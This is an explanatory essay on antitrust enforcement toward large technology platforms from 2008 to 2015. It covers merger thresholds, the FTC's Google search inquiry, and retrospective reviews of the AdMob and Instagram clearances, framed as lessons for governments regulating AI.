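# What the rise of the large technology platforms (2008–2015) teaches governments about AI

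## What was the platform era, and how do governments review mergers?

Between 2008 and 2015 the smartphone joined the personal computer as a way to get online, and for many people replaced it. Over the same years five American companies (Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft) took roughly the form they have today. Each runs at least one platform, a service that connects different groups, such as users, software developers and advertisers, and becomes more useful as more of them join. The five also bought many younger companies, and competition authorities, the agencies that enforce the laws against monopoly, allowed almost all of those purchases. Governments deciding how to treat artificial intelligence (AI) now look back at that record, partly because several of the same companies are prominent in AI.

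Apple began selling the iPhone in 2007, and in July 2008 it opened the App Store, through which outside developers could sell programs to iPhone owners. The first phone running Android, Google's operating system, went on sale that October. Google already led in web search, and in March 2008 it had completed its purchase of DoubleClick, whose technology delivered display advertisements to other firms' websites. In 2012 Facebook sold shares to the public, passed a billion monthly users and bought Instagram, a photo-sharing app launched in 2010. It bought the messaging app WhatsApp in 2014. Amazon, already a very large online shop, built a second business renting out computing power, and in 2015 it reported that unit's results separately for the first time. Microsoft bought the calling service Skype in 2011 but struggled in phones. It bought Nokia's handset business in 2014, wrote off about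 $7.6 billion the next year, and grew through business software and rented computing instead.

### Why platform markets end up with few firms

A messaging app becomes more useful to a person, and harder to leave, as more of their friends join. Economists call this gain in value a network effect. In *Merger Policy in Digital Markets*, a study that grew out of work for the UK's competition authority, Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues (2019) explain that a market with network effects can tip into monopoly, and that a newcomer with a better product may still fail to displace the leader. Firms then compete mainly *for* the market, to become its next leader, because there is little left to gain from competing *within* it.

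Multi-homing, the use of several competing services at once, has the opposite effect. Many people keep two or three messaging apps on one phone, so they can join a new one without giving up the old. When the European Commission reviewed Microsoft's purchase of Skype, it learned that 20 to 30% of the people on Microsoft's own messenger already used Skype. It also noted that most people call an inner circle of four to six, a group small enough to switch services together. But multi-homing between the merging firms themselves can add to their power, a point Argentesi and colleagues take from newer work on advertising. If one company comes to own both services a person uses, an advertiser who wants that person's attention has one seller to deal with instead of two.

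Defaults weaken multi-homing further. A default is the service a device uses unless its owner changes it. If the search box on a new phone leads to one search engine, most owners will keep using it, even though they could reach a rival in a few taps.

Large platforms also benefit from scale. An improvement to a search engine costs about as much to develop for a million users as for a billion, so the firm with a billion has far more reason to pay for it. The legal scholar Hemphill argues in *Disruptive Incumbents* (2019) that machine learning (software that learns from examples) strengthened this effect for Google, Facebook and Amazon and made data more valuable. Amazon can recommend books based on what earlier customers bought, while a new entrant has no such history. Hemphill adds that the return on extra data eventually falls. It may fall slowly, though. Even at Google's size, about half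 of the data points it collected to predict clicks on advertisements were unique and so did not help with prediction.

If the chance of being replaced is the main check on a leading platform, young firms that might replace it matter more than they would in an ordinary market. In *Nascent Competitors*, Hemphill and Wu define a nascent competitor as a firm whose prospective innovation seriously threatens an incumbent, meaning a firm that already leads the market. The nascent competitor is not yet a serious rival and may never become one. Hemphill's example is Instagram shortly after its launch, though he concedes that an independent Instagram might have failed against Facebook.

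### How a merger review runs

In the United States two agencies share the work, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, the buyer and the seller in a large deal must notify both agencies and wait before closing. What counts as large changes every year with national income. These are the amounts for 2026, from the FTC's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 7A of the Clayton Act*:

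| Value of the deal | Must the firms notify? |
| --- | --- |
| Up to $133.9 million | No |
| Above $133.9 million, up to $535.5 million | Only if the firms themselves are big enough |
| Above $535.5 million | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

Acquisitions of start-ups can go unreported under the rules in the middle row. One firm must have at least $267.8 million in annual sales or total assets, which any large platform has. The other normally needs $26.8 million in either. But the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* sets a higher sales threshold for targets outside manufacturing. Such a target needs $26.8 million in assets or $267.8 million in sales, according to *Increases to U.S. Merger Notification Thresholds Announced (UPDATED)* from the legal news service JD Supra.

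Suppose a platform pays $500 million for an app with twenty employees, no sales and $15 million in the bank. The deal falls in the middle row, and the app has too few assets to require a filing, so neither firm has to notify the government. If the app had $30 million in the bank, both firms would have to file. At a price of $536 million, they would have to file regardless of the app's assets.

A threshold that counts only turnover, meaning annual sales, misses even more. Under the main EU test, a deal goes to the European Commission only if at least two of the firms each have more than €250 million of turnover within the EU. A free app that has not started selling advertising has a turnover near zero, however many people use it. The test does not count the purchase price, which shows what the buyer thinks the app could become. WhatsApp fell below the EU thresholds, and the Commission reviewed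 the deal only because Facebook asked it to, in place of several national authorities.

Once the US firms have filed, the FTC and the Department of Justice decide which of them will review the deal, and the firms wait 30 days. The filing requires limited information. The firms hand over the contract, their accounts and any internal studies of the deal's effect on competition, but they do not have to define the market or calculate their share of it, as Collins (2026) notes in *Unit 2. The DOJ/FTC Merger Review Process*, written for law students at Georgetown University. The agencies expanded the form in 2025, but a federal court struck down the change in February 2026, and they went back to the old form.

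Most of the evidence therefore comes later, if at all. If the agency needs more than 30 days, it sends each firm a "second request" for documents and data, and may interview staff and others who know the industry. The firms cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and, usually, another 30 days have passed. The agency can then drop the matter, agree on conditions that would restore competition, or ask a federal judge to stop the deal. Collins cites figures from the law firm Dechert showing that significant investigations took an average of 7.1 months in 2011 and 2012, and 9.9 months in the first half of 2026. These figures exclude the many investigations that end without a public announcement.

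During those months the reviewer has to forecast the merger's effects. It needs a theory of harm, which is a specific account of how the deal would reduce competition, and it has to compare the future with the merger to the counterfactual, the future without it. The counterfactual is hard to predict for a young firm. Argentesi and colleagues list several possibilities: the target might grow on its own, grow with investors' money, or go to a different buyer who would use it against the incumbent. Of the almost 300 firms that Google, Facebook and Amazon bought between 2008 and 2018, nearly 60% were four years old or younger, so reviewers had little track record to base a forecast on. A merger can also harm competition when the buyer and the target are not rivals. For example, a phone maker that buys the best camera app can hurt other phone makers by keeping the app from them.

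If the agency finds nothing to act on, the deal proceeds. This is called clearance, though in American usage the word also covers the step in which the two agencies divide up the cases. The FTC sometimes sends a closing letter, but according to its *Closing Letters* page, a decision to close may reflect the agency's priorities or how it wants to spend its resources, and the agency may act later. The FTC (2012) closed its Instagram investigation by five votes to none, and told the companies in writing that this was not a finding that the deal was lawful. Neither action nor inaction by the agencies under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act bars a later case against any deal, at any time. When the FTC sued over Instagram and WhatsApp in 2020, Facebook complained in *Lawsuits Filed by the FTC and the State Attorneys General* (2020) that the agency wanted "a do-over", which the law allows. It is harder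 to say how long after closing a challenge can come, and as of what date a court should judge the deal's effect. Calvani and Hedge (2020), in *Review of Consummated Mergers*, single out these questions as the important legal issues.

### Two American laws, and the British and European tests

American authorities can challenge an acquisition under two statutes. One is Section 7 of the Clayton Act, which forbids a purchase if its effect "may be substantially to lessen competition" or if it could help a monopoly to form. The word "may" means that the harm has to be likely but need not be certain, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *Pre-Merger Review and Challenges Under the Clayton Act*. The buyer need not be a monopolist. *The Forgotten Anti-Monopoly Law* (2025), an article in the Texas Law Review, reports that federal enforcers have recently brought more cases under Section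 7 than under any other antitrust provision.

Section 2 of the Sherman Act covers monopolization. The government has to prove that the firm holds monopoly power, which is a heavier burden than Section 7 imposes, and that it gained or kept that power by something other than a better product. Lawyers usually associate Section 2 with conduct that shuts rivals out, but Hemphill argues that it also covers the purchase of a nascent competitor. He thinks it sometimes fits such purchases better than Section 7, because courts applying Section 2 have accepted that the target need not operate in the same market as the buyer. In 2012, for example, a photo app and a social network might have counted as separate markets even if the two firms were likely to become competitors. The FTC's 2020 suit against Facebook was a monopolization case.

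The British and European legal tests resemble Section 7. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looks for a substantial lessening of competition, and the European Commission for a significant impediment to effective competition. The procedures differ. American agencies must persuade a court to block a deal, while the CMA and the Commission can prohibit one themselves. Courts examine the substance of the Commission's decisions more closely than that of the CMA's decisions, according to *Government Proposes Reset of the UK's Competition Regime* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Willkie.

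The UK can also review the purchase of a firm without revenue, because the CMA can use a "share of supply" test as well as a turnover test. The test, described in *Refining the UK competition regime* by the law firm Macfarlanes, requires that both firms supply or buy the same kind of goods or services, "of any description", and together account for at least 25% of them in the UK or a substantial part of it. The CMA chooses how to measure this share, so it could count users of photo apps, for example, instead of sales. Businesses dislike the uncertainty, and in January 2026 the government proposed narrowing the test.

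The European Commission has also been changing its approach, and adopted new merger guidelines in December 2026. They will apply to deals notified from 1 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times in *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026). They include the Commission's first guidance on killer acquisitions, in which a company buys another to end its competing product. The guidelines do not change the turnover thresholds, which are set in separate legislation.

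### The two ways to be wrong

Because a review is a forecast, some bad decisions are unavoidable. Under-enforcement means allowing mergers or conduct that cause harm. Over-enforcement means blocking harmless ones and losing their benefits, such as a product reaching more people because a bigger firm backs it. Unless an authority gets better at forecasting, being stricter will reduce the first error but increase the second, and being more lenient will do the reverse.

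A little arithmetic helps here. Call *p* the probability that a merger would do harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *B* the benefit that the public loses if the authority blocks a harmless merger. Clearing the deal costs *p* × *H* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*) × *B*. Blocking is the better bet when

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

At *p* = 50%, that holds whenever the harm is bigger than the benefit. At *p* = 10%, the harm has to be more than nine times as big. This is a simplification, because an authority can also impose conditions and nobody knows any of the three numbers precisely, but it shows why people disagree about purchases of nascent competitors. The chance that any one start-up would have grown into a serious rival is usually small, but if it would have, the loss may be very large, because network effects can protect the incumbent for years. Argentesi and colleagues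 similarly call wrongful clearances particularly costly in digital markets.

Section 7 is hard to reconcile with this calculation, because a court that insists on likely harm looks mostly at the probability, *p*. A merger with a one-in-ten chance of doing enormous damage could therefore pass in court even if its expected harm exceeded its expected benefit. Hemphill and Wu hold that enforcement is justified, as policy and under existing precedent, even when the target's eventual importance is uncertain. Yun (2020), in *Are We Dropping the Crystal Ball?*, is more sceptical. Any judgment about a nascent competitor is speculative, since a company that might have become the next dominant platform might equally have failed.

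*Nascent Competitors* favours stronger enforcement after a merger because waiting removes some of the guesswork. A few years on, the authority can see how strong the target became and how durable the incumbent's power was. But a late remedy is disruptive, since by then the buyer may have merged the two firms' staff, software and data.

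## Why did regulators hold back?

Competition authorities were lenient about company conduct as well as mergers in these years. The FTC let Google buy AdMob, a mobile advertising firm, in 2010 and Facebook buy Instagram in 2012. In January 2013 it closed its main inquiry into Google's search engine without suing.

People who look back on these years usually give one of four explanations. Officials may have been too close to companies they saw as national champions. They may have worried more about intervening wrongly than about failing to act when they should have. The law may have required proof that nobody could supply about free, fast-changing products. Or the agencies may have lacked the staff and technical knowledge to anticipate how the market would develop. The Google inquiry is the best case for testing all four, because hundreds of pages of the FTC's internal arguments have since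 become public.

### The Google search inquiry

Google handled about 71% of general web searches in 2012, as Bergqvist notes in *Revisiting FTC's 2013 Google Decision* (2021). Sites that specialised in one kind of search, such as Yelp for local businesses and NexTag for shopping, relied on Google for visitors but also competed with services that Google was adding to its results page. Several complained, as did Microsoft, whose Bing was Google's main rival. The FTC opened an investigation in June 2011 that lasted 19 months.

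Most of the complaints concerned four practices. The first was "search bias": rivals accused Google of displaying its own shopping and local results prominently and pushing rivals' results down the page. The second was "scraping", or copying rivals' content, such as Yelp's reviews, into Google's own local pages. When sites objected, Google allegedly threatened to drop them from its search results. Third, Google's contracts restricted software that would have let a small business run one advertising campaign on both Google and Bing. Fourth, Google had exclusive agreements with websites that put its search box and advertisements on their pages.

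In a memo dated 8 August, lawyers in the competition bureau of the FTC (2012) advised suing over three of the four practices. The commissioners decided not to sue over any of them.

| Practice | Lawyers' advice, August 2012 | Outcome, January 2013 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search bias | Do not sue ("a close call") | Closed, by five votes to none |
| Scraping | Sue | Google promised to let sites opt out |
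| Limits on advertising software | Sue | Google promised to drop them |
| Exclusive deals with websites | Sue | No action |

The FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission Regarding Google's Search Practices* (2013) explains why the commissioners voted not to sue Google over search bias. They accepted that Google had moved all but one or two comparison-shopping sites off the first page of results, and that those sites had lost a lot of traffic. But they concluded that Google had made the changes mainly to improve its results. Click data suggested that users benefited, other search engines had adopted similar designs, and Google moved its own content down when that content made the page worse. In a lawsuit, a court would have had to second-guess how a company designs its product.

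Three of the five commissioners reported strong concerns about scraping, and two had strong concerns about the advertising limits. Even so, the FTC accepted a letter in which Google promised to change both practices for five years. At the FTC's *Google Press Conference* (2013), chairman Jon Leibowitz said that the deal brought consumers more relief, faster, than any other option, and that the FTC could treat a broken promise as illegal deception. Commissioner Edith Ramirez objected to the form of the promises, and Ohlhausen wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Maureen K. Ohlhausen* (2013) that she would have closed the case with no remedy. Bergqvist reports that further inquiry traced the complaint about the exclusive deals to a misunderstanding.

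The public learned of the lawyers' advice in 2015, when the FTC mistakenly released every other page of the August memo in answer to a records request. In 2021 Politico published 312 pages of internal documents, including a memo in which the FTC's economists opposed a suit. The lawyers and economists had disagreed about facts as well as law. The lawyers, using Google's own documents, found that phones' share of searches had grown from 9.5% to 17.3% during 2011, and they expected phones to overtake desktop computers. The economists put the share at about 8% and treated it as minor. They also called the effort of changing a phone's default search engine "trivial", since it took only a few taps. By 2021, according to Politico, about 62% of searches came from phones and tablets, nearly all of which used Google by default.

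Politico also reported that the lawyers had urged a suit over the contracts that made Google the default on phones. Bergqvist otherwise thinks the decision has aged well, but considers the failure to deal with Android its one real omission. He asks why the FTC did not at least get Google to include Android in its promises.

Manne and Auer (2021), in *The FTC Did Not 'Fumble the Future' in Its Google Search Investigation*, reply that the lawyers made mistakes too. The lawyers wrote that 92% of visitors to local review sites came from Google, while the economists estimated that Google supplied 10 to 20% of the traffic to specialised sites in general. The 92% figure came from Yelp, an interested party, and apparently left out people using Yelp's app, who made about 40% of its searches. The lawyers were also badly wrong to see little room for growth in online advertising outside search and social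 media.

Officials have defended the outcome mainly by pointing to the staff's advice. Three commissioners of the FTC (2015) said that the decision on search matched the recommendations of the competition bureau, the economics bureau and the general counsel. That is accurate for search bias but not for the other practices, where the commissioners said only that some staff lawyers had raised concerns. Google's Lipscomb (2021), in *The 2012 FTC staff papers*, calls the recommendations on search design "clear and unambiguous", although the staff lawyers had called the question close. By then the agency was less sure of its record and, according to Marketplace's *The FTC had a monopoly lawsuit against Google in its sights* (2021), told a House hearing that it should examine its past decisions.

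### Access to the White House

After the 2008 financial crisis, technology was one of the few parts of the American economy that looked healthy. *AI poses a new antitrust problem*, written by a former FTC litigation official in the Financial Times, says that Washington saw Facebook and Google as national champions and welcomed their chief executives like dignitaries. The official joined the agency only in 2021, so this is an interpretation, not first-hand testimony. But President Obama expressed a similar view at the time. In a 2015 interview, he defended Google and Facebook against European regulators, whose motives he thought were partly commercial, and said, "We have owned the internet."

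Google had unusual access to the White House. The Intercept (2016), working with the watchdog group Campaign for Accountability, used visitor logs to count 427 meetings there between January 2009 and October 2015. The yearly number rose from 32 in 2009 to 97 in 2014. Tech Transparency Project's *Google's White House Meetings* attributes 363 of the meetings to Google employees and 64 to companies that belonged to Google's chairman, Eric Schmidt. The Intercept also counted 55 moves from Google into government and 197 in the other direction. The counts of moves include political campaigns, and law and lobbying firms that had worked for Google.

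There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. Oracle, which was suing Google over Android, later confirmed that it had helped fund the project. The logs list visitors' names but often omit the subject of the meeting. The event description was blank for more than 205,000 visits, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *White House visitor logs riddled with holes*. Many of Google's meetings were probably about technical help, since its engineers helped rescue the government's health insurance website in 2013.

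The timing of Google's contacts with officials looks worse than the totals. In October 2012 the Los Angeles Times' *FTC investigators said to recommend antitrust suit against Google* (2012) reported that most commissioners, including Leibowitz, had voiced concerns internally about Google's practices. A Wall Street Journal article attached to the privacy group EPIC's *Freedom of Information Act Request and Expedited Processing* (2015) describes the next few weeks. Google's lobbyist and its antitrust counsel visited a White House technology adviser on 13 November. Larry Page, Google's co-founder, discussed a settlement with the FTC on 27 November, and Schmidt met a senior adviser to the president three days later. By the end of the month the FTC had decided not to sue.

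Nobody has shown that the White House intervened. People familiar with the 13 November meeting told the Journal that it was about patents. Leibowitz said he would never discuss an investigation with anyone at the White House, and the FTC told EPIC it had found no records of communications with the White House about the case. The Intercept itself found no evidence of a quid pro quo. The FTC did listen to Google, though. NLPC's *FTC Chair Ramirez Asked About Contradictions in Senate Testimony* (2016), a letter from a conservative advocacy group, quotes an email from Google's lobbyist about how the FTC might publicly defend its decision. The commissioners issued their 2015 statement two days after that email.

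The timing also weakens the political explanation. The lawyers advised against a search-bias suit in August 2012, before that round of meetings, so lobbying could at most have affected the other three practices. Politicians also pushed the other way, since senators had asked for the investigation. Ohlhausen, one of the two Republican commissioners, wanted less action than the Democrats took.

### The fear of intervening wrongly

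In 1984 Frank Easterbrook, a law professor in Chicago who soon became a federal judge, published "The Limits of Antitrust". He argued that courts often cannot tell a harmful business practice from a useful one they do not yet understand. If a court wrongly condemns a useful practice, the precedent binds every firm, and the public may lose the benefit for good. If a court wrongly tolerates a harmful one, the monopolist's high prices will attract competitors, who will eventually erode its market power. Easterbrook concluded that the law should lean towards tolerance, and that plaintiffs should have to pass several screening tests, such as showing that the firm has market power, before a court examines the practice closely.

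Twenty years later the Supreme Court took a similar view in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). A customer of a rival phone company had accused Verizon of giving competitors poor access to its network. The Court rejected the claim and warned against expanding monopolization law because of the harm from "false positives", its term for over-enforcement.

American internet policy leaned the same way. In 1997 the Clinton administration published its *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, whose first principle was that the private sector should lead. The administration still considered protecting competition a proper task of government, and it sued Microsoft for monopolization the following year. But the framework made it normal to assume that online markets would correct themselves unless someone could show otherwise.

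Easterbrook's reasoning is recognisable in the Google file. Ken Heyer, one of the FTC's economists, wrote that prediction was difficult but unavoidable. He saw no remedy for Google's treatment of rival sites that would be both effective and proportionate, because a mild order would achieve little and a harsh one would do more harm than good. Leibowitz gave reporters a milder version of the argument, saying that search was a very dynamic industry, so "you want to be careful before you apply sanctions". Peter Levitas, deputy head of the competition bureau, said at the same event that the rules were the same in any industry and that the pace of change had made no difference to how the FTC applied them.

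Manne and Auer still defend this position. They argue that if nearly everyone misjudged the future of search, the market was uncertain, and uncertainty is a reason against intervening. They add that Europe's later remedies against Google disappointed the people who had asked for them, which fits Heyer's worry.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that the market will correct the error when regulators wrongly tolerate a practice. High prices cannot draw competitors into a market where users pay nothing, and network effects and defaults can keep a better newcomer out. Uncertainty favours restraint only if wrongly holding back does less harm than wrongly intervening, or is easier to reverse, which is the point in dispute. Leibowitz told reporters that the FTC could always reopen the case. It never did, and the Justice Department did not sue Google until 2020.

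Obama's first antitrust chief, Christine Varney, had tried to move away from this approach. In May 2009 she withdrew a Bush-era Justice Department report on monopolization because she thought it created too many hurdles to enforcement. Yet through 2015 the department filed just one monopolization suit, against a hospital in Texas. This suggests that the courts mattered more than the department's official doctrine.

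### What a court would have demanded

Leibowitz estimated that defendants had won 16 of the last 17 antitrust cases at the Supreme Court. The August memo lists several private suits against Google that judges had dismissed, often without reaching the main issue. In a section on the risks of litigation, the lawyers worried about whether they could prove that Google's monopoly would last, and about how a judge would view search changes that plainly helped users. Bergqvist points out that American law allows a company to profit from a monopoly, so the FTC could not sue Google for that alone.

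Nobody could supply some of the facts regulators needed. The case against Google's exclusive deals depended on the claim that they kept Bing too small to improve. Search engines learn from clicks, so if most people choose the second result, it moves up to first place. Sergey Brin, a Google co-founder, testified that doubling the number of searches might improve quality by about 1%. Microsoft agreed that the gains shrink as a search engine grows, but the two companies disagreed about how much more Bing stood to gain, and neither could say how many searches would be enough.

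Section 5 of the FTC Act gave the FTC another route. It bans "unfair methods of competition", including some that other antitrust laws do not reach, and private parties cannot sue for damages over a violation of Section 5 alone. The FTC used it against Google over patents on the day it closed the search inquiry. Using it more widely would have met resistance in Congress. Lofgren and Eshoo (2013), who represented Silicon Valley districts, welcomed the outcome in *Reps. Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo Statements on FTC-Google Settlement*, and Lofgren praised the FTC for not stretching its jurisdiction.

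The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology firms, argues that merger reviewers look for a large share of a well-defined market and a price that might rise. Instagram had neither. The institute calls this the "kiss of death" for the inquiries into Facebook's purchases. It also quotes FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, who regards inaction as a policy choice like any other. She has a point, because the agencies chose which cases to risk losing, and an agency that brings only the cases it expects to win will rarely change the law.

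Later rulings suggest that the agency's lawyers judged the odds of winning a search-bias case well, and that its leaders were too cautious about phones. When other enforcers sued Google, a federal judge threw out the claim about demoting specialised sites but held in 2024 that the contracts making Google the default search engine had unlawfully protected its monopoly.

### Staff, money and technical knowledge

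The FTC had about 1,200 employees in 2012, down from more than 1,700 in the late 1970s. Its budget of a little over $300 million had to cover fraud, privacy and false advertising as well as antitrust, in a year when Google's revenue was about $50 billion. The FTC staff investigating Google received more than nine million pages of documents and had time to read only a small part of them closely. Google could also hire former senior FTC officials. The FTC addressed its closing letter to Susan Creighton, a lawyer for Google who had once run the FTC's competition bureau. *The Role for Economic Analysis in the FTC's Google Investigation* (Salinger and Levinson, 2013) discloses that Michael Salinger, who had run the FTC's economics bureau, consulted for Google during the inquiry.

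Yet ignorance does not explain the outcome well. The agency had recently hired its first chief technologist, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten, who worked on the case, and it brought in a prominent trial lawyer as special counsel. Its lawyers made the right forecast about phones, using documents from the companies building the market. But it seems that nobody had the job of settling the disagreement between the lawyers and the economists. The published memos from senior officials thank both staffs and lean towards the economists, and they show no sign that anyone checked which staff was right about phones.

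### The cases that officials did bring

The agencies did act against technology firms. In 2008 Google gave up an advertising deal with Yahoo after the Justice Department said it would sue. The FTC sued the chipmaker Intel in 2009 over its treatment of rivals and settled the next year. In 2010 the Justice Department sued Google, Apple and four other companies over promises not to recruit each other's staff. It allowed Google to buy the flight-data company ITA Software in 2011 only on conditions, and in 2013 it won a trial against Apple for conspiring with publishers to raise e-book prices. The FTC fined Google $22.5 million in 2012 for breaking a privacy agreement.

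The Justice Department even undid a small technology merger. In 2012, Bazaarvoice, which supplied software for customer reviews, bought its main competitor, PowerReviews. The deal was too small to require notification, but the department sued after the merger closed and won in 2014.

Google and Apple were among the defendants in these cases, which is evidence that political ties to the White House did not protect companies from enforcement. Nearly all the cases involved an agreement between companies, a product with a price or a rival that already had customers. The agencies held back where the product was free and the harm had not yet happened.

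American politics and law cannot fully explain regulators' reluctance, because Europe hesitated too. The European Commission was investigating the same Google practices and did not answer to the White House. Its law was also easier to use, because it did not have to prove that Google's conduct had already harmed competition. Still, in May 2012 its competition commissioner, Joaquín Almunia, invited Google to settle. The Commission ruled against Google's treatment of shopping sites only in 2017, under a new commissioner and with a revised theory of harm. The difference in law probably explains why Europe eventually acted on shopping results and the FTC did not.

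The record best supports the legal and intellectual explanations, which reinforced each other. Judges had come to share the fear of false positives, and officials who expected to face those judges asked for more proof than a young market could provide. Politics made restraint comfortable and may have helped Google avoid a lawsuit over scraping and advertising by making promises instead, but the evidence for that is circumstantial. Staff shortages mattered less than the agency's failure to resolve an internal factual dispute. On phones, the officials who made the decision had the better forecast but did not act on it.

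## What did merger reviewers predict, and what happened?

The Google search inquiry concerned past conduct, but a merger review is mostly a forecast that can be checked later. Four reviews from these years are worth checking: those of Google's purchases of the advertising network AdMob and the navigation app Waze, and of Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. The reviewers cleared all four purchases.

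When a merger clearance looks wrong today, officials may have misread the evidence, or they may have read it well and been unlucky. The most careful attempt to separate the two comes from Lear, an Italian economics consultancy that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) hired to re-examine past decisions (CMA, *Assessment of merger control decisions in digital markets*, 2019). These included the Instagram and Waze decisions, both made by the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), one of the CMA's two predecessors. In *Ex-post Assessment of Merger Control Decisions in Digital Markets*, Argentesi, Buccirossi and colleagues (2019), who had access to internal documents, asked whether each decision was reasonable on the evidence that officials had or could have obtained, and then looked separately at how the market developed. Nobody has done the same for AdMob and WhatsApp, so the best evidence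 there is what critics wrote at the time and what the European Commission found out later.

### Google and AdMob

AdMob sold advertising space for more than 15,000 app developers and mobile websites. Google, which ran a competing network, agreed in November 2009 to buy AdMob for $750 million. Estimates of AdMob's revenue that year ranged from $31 million to $60 million, so the price was at least twelve times annual revenue.

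The FTC was concerned that the two leading networks would stop competing with each other, and it found good evidence for this. Each company regarded the other as its main rival and made business decisions in response to it. The FTC's *Statement of the Commission Concerning Google/AdMob* (2010) says the deal had "appeared likely to lead to a substantial lessening of competition", which is close to the wording of Section 7, but the commissioners voted 5–0 to let it through.

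Apple changed the commissioners' minds. It had tried to buy AdMob before Google did, according to eWeek's *Google, Apple Gird for Mobile Display Ad Feast*. It then bought the third-largest network, Quattro Wireless, and in April 2010 it announced iAd, its own network for advertisements inside iPhone apps. The commissioners expected Apple to become a strong competitor quickly because it knew the app developers, had data on iPhone users that would help it target advertisements, and set the rules that developers had to follow. Much of AdMob's business came from iPhones, so the commissioners thought that AdMob's current market share would be a poor guide to its future.

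That left phones running Google's Android system, where Apple would not sell advertisements. The commissioners reasoned that Google needed plenty of cheap apps on Android to compete with the iPhone, so it would not risk losing them by offering worse terms to developers who relied on advertising income. They also expected other phone makers to support rival networks.

The vote took place on 21 May 2010, before iAd opened on 1 July. At first the forecast looked excellent. In September the research firm IDC expected Apple to finish the year with 21% of American mobile advertising, and Google to fall from 27% to the same share (Elmer-DeWitt, 2010, *Apple is grabbing mobile ad share from Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Nokia*).

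By 2012 Apple's share of American mobile display advertising (banners, video and the like, as opposed to search advertisements) had fallen to 6%, according to figures from the research firm eMarketer in Berthiaume's *Facebook Takes Lead in Mobile Display Ad Revenue* (2012). It was 5.4% in 2015, according to Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Apple Shuts Down iAd Sales Business* (2016). BuzzFeed News blamed iAd's high prices and Apple's tight control over how advertisers could use it. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had conceded in 2014 that iAd was a "very small" part of the company. In January 2016 Apple announced that it would close the network, and it ended its agreements with developers on 30 June, as AppleInsider's *Apple reminds developers of impending iAd App Network shutdown* (2016) reported.

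*Analysis of the FTC's Decision Not to Block Google's Acquisition of AdMob* (Stutz and Brunell, 2010) gives a good idea of how much of this the FTC could have foreseen, because it was published only 17 days after the vote, for the American Antitrust Institute, which generally favours stronger enforcement. Stutz and Brunell called the decision understandable and thought Apple might even come to dominate advertising inside apps, so the FTC was not alone in overrating iAd. But they also noticed that iAd served only apps, which did nothing for advertisers and publishers on mobile websites, and they doubted that two networks, each with its own phones, would compete hard enough to protect anyone.

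Their paper also describes iAd's unusual pricing. Other networks charged either for showing an advertisement or for each click on it, but Apple charged for both, at $10 per thousand showings plus $2 per click. If one viewer in a hundred clicked, a thousand showings cost $30, of which $20 was for clicks. The pricing that later contributed to iAd's failure was therefore public before the FTC voted, but it was harder to know whether advertisers would accept it.

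The deal may have done less harm than the failed forecast suggests. The Pew Research Center's *Digital news revenue* (2016) reports that Google's share of American mobile display advertising fell from 12% in 2014 to 9% in 2015, while Facebook, a strong rival that the FTC's statement had not mentioned, reached 38%. But these figures are weak evidence on the FTC's narrower concern, which was about networks that sell advertising space for others. Most of Facebook's revenue came from ads in its own app, and a developer who wanted to sell space in a game could not use Facebook's news feed to do it. Nobody can tell how an independent AdMob would have done.

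Almost everyone also underestimated how large the market would become. US spending on mobile advertising was $416 million in 2009, and Stutz and Brunell quote a forecast of $3 billion for 2013. Actual spending that year was $10.7 billion, according to the Pew Research Center's *Digital News — Revenue* (2015).

### Facebook and Instagram

Facebook offered $1 billion for Instagram in April 2012. Instagram was free, carried no advertising and had no significant revenue. The OFT cleared the deal on 14 August in *Facebook / Instagram Inc* (2012), its first review of a social media merger, according to Out-Law (2012).

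The OFT first looked at competition between photo apps, because Facebook had just launched one called Facebook Camera. Based on downloads, it concluded that several other camera apps were stronger competitors to Instagram than Facebook was. It also thought photo apps were unattractive to advertisers because people spent little time in them.

The OFT then considered whether Instagram might grow into a social network or a competitor for advertising money. It saw no reason to think Instagram was uniquely placed to challenge Facebook, and it thought Facebook's main competition for advertisers came from other companies. It took Instagram's growth from 1.4 million users to about 24 million as a sign that barriers to growth were low and that other apps could do the same.

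That inference is reasonable in most markets. But where network effects are strong, such fast growth may instead be a sign that the market is tipping towards one firm, which would then be harder to replace. To tell which was happening, the OFT would have needed to look at how many other photo apps had grown this fast and how much people used them.

Argentesi and colleagues did look at use, with figures for September 2012, the month after the clearance:

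| App | Total minutes of use | Minutes per user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram | 16.4 million | 6.5 |
| Twitter | 12.2 million | 8.0 |
| Photobucket | 0.5 million | 1.8 |

Photobucket was the only established photo app with available data, and the figures leave out time spent on Wi-Fi. Still, Instagram held people's attention about as well as Twitter, an established social network that sold advertising. Dividing the first column by the second gives Instagram roughly 2.5 million users in this sample and Twitter 1.5 million. Some of the companies the OFT consulted had also disagreed with its view of photo apps and advertisers.

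The last concern was that Facebook would use Instagram against other social networks. People took pictures with Instagram and then posted them elsewhere, including on Twitter. If Facebook made that difficult, Twitter would suffer. The OFT thought Facebook had no reason to do so, because Instagram appealed to people who wanted to share their photos elsewhere, and it would lose users if they couldn't. By the end of 2012, Instagram photos no longer appeared in Twitter feeds and users saw a link to Instagram instead, but Instagram kept growing.

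This is the clearest mistake in the four files, and it became apparent after about four months. The OFT assumed it knew how much Instagram's users cared about posting to other networks, when it could have investigated. Argentesi and colleagues add that Facebook's incentive was bound to change over time. A photo app needs other networks while it is small, but it can cut them off once everybody uses it.

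The wider forecast was also wrong. Instagram added direct messages and photo tagging, began selling advertisements in Britain in 2015, and grew from 14 million British users in March 2015 to 26 million in September 2018. It became especially valuable to Facebook among young people, because many of those who had lost interest in Facebook had moved to Instagram. In 2017, Britons aged 18 to 24 spent 43% of their social media time on Instagram and 8% on Facebook.

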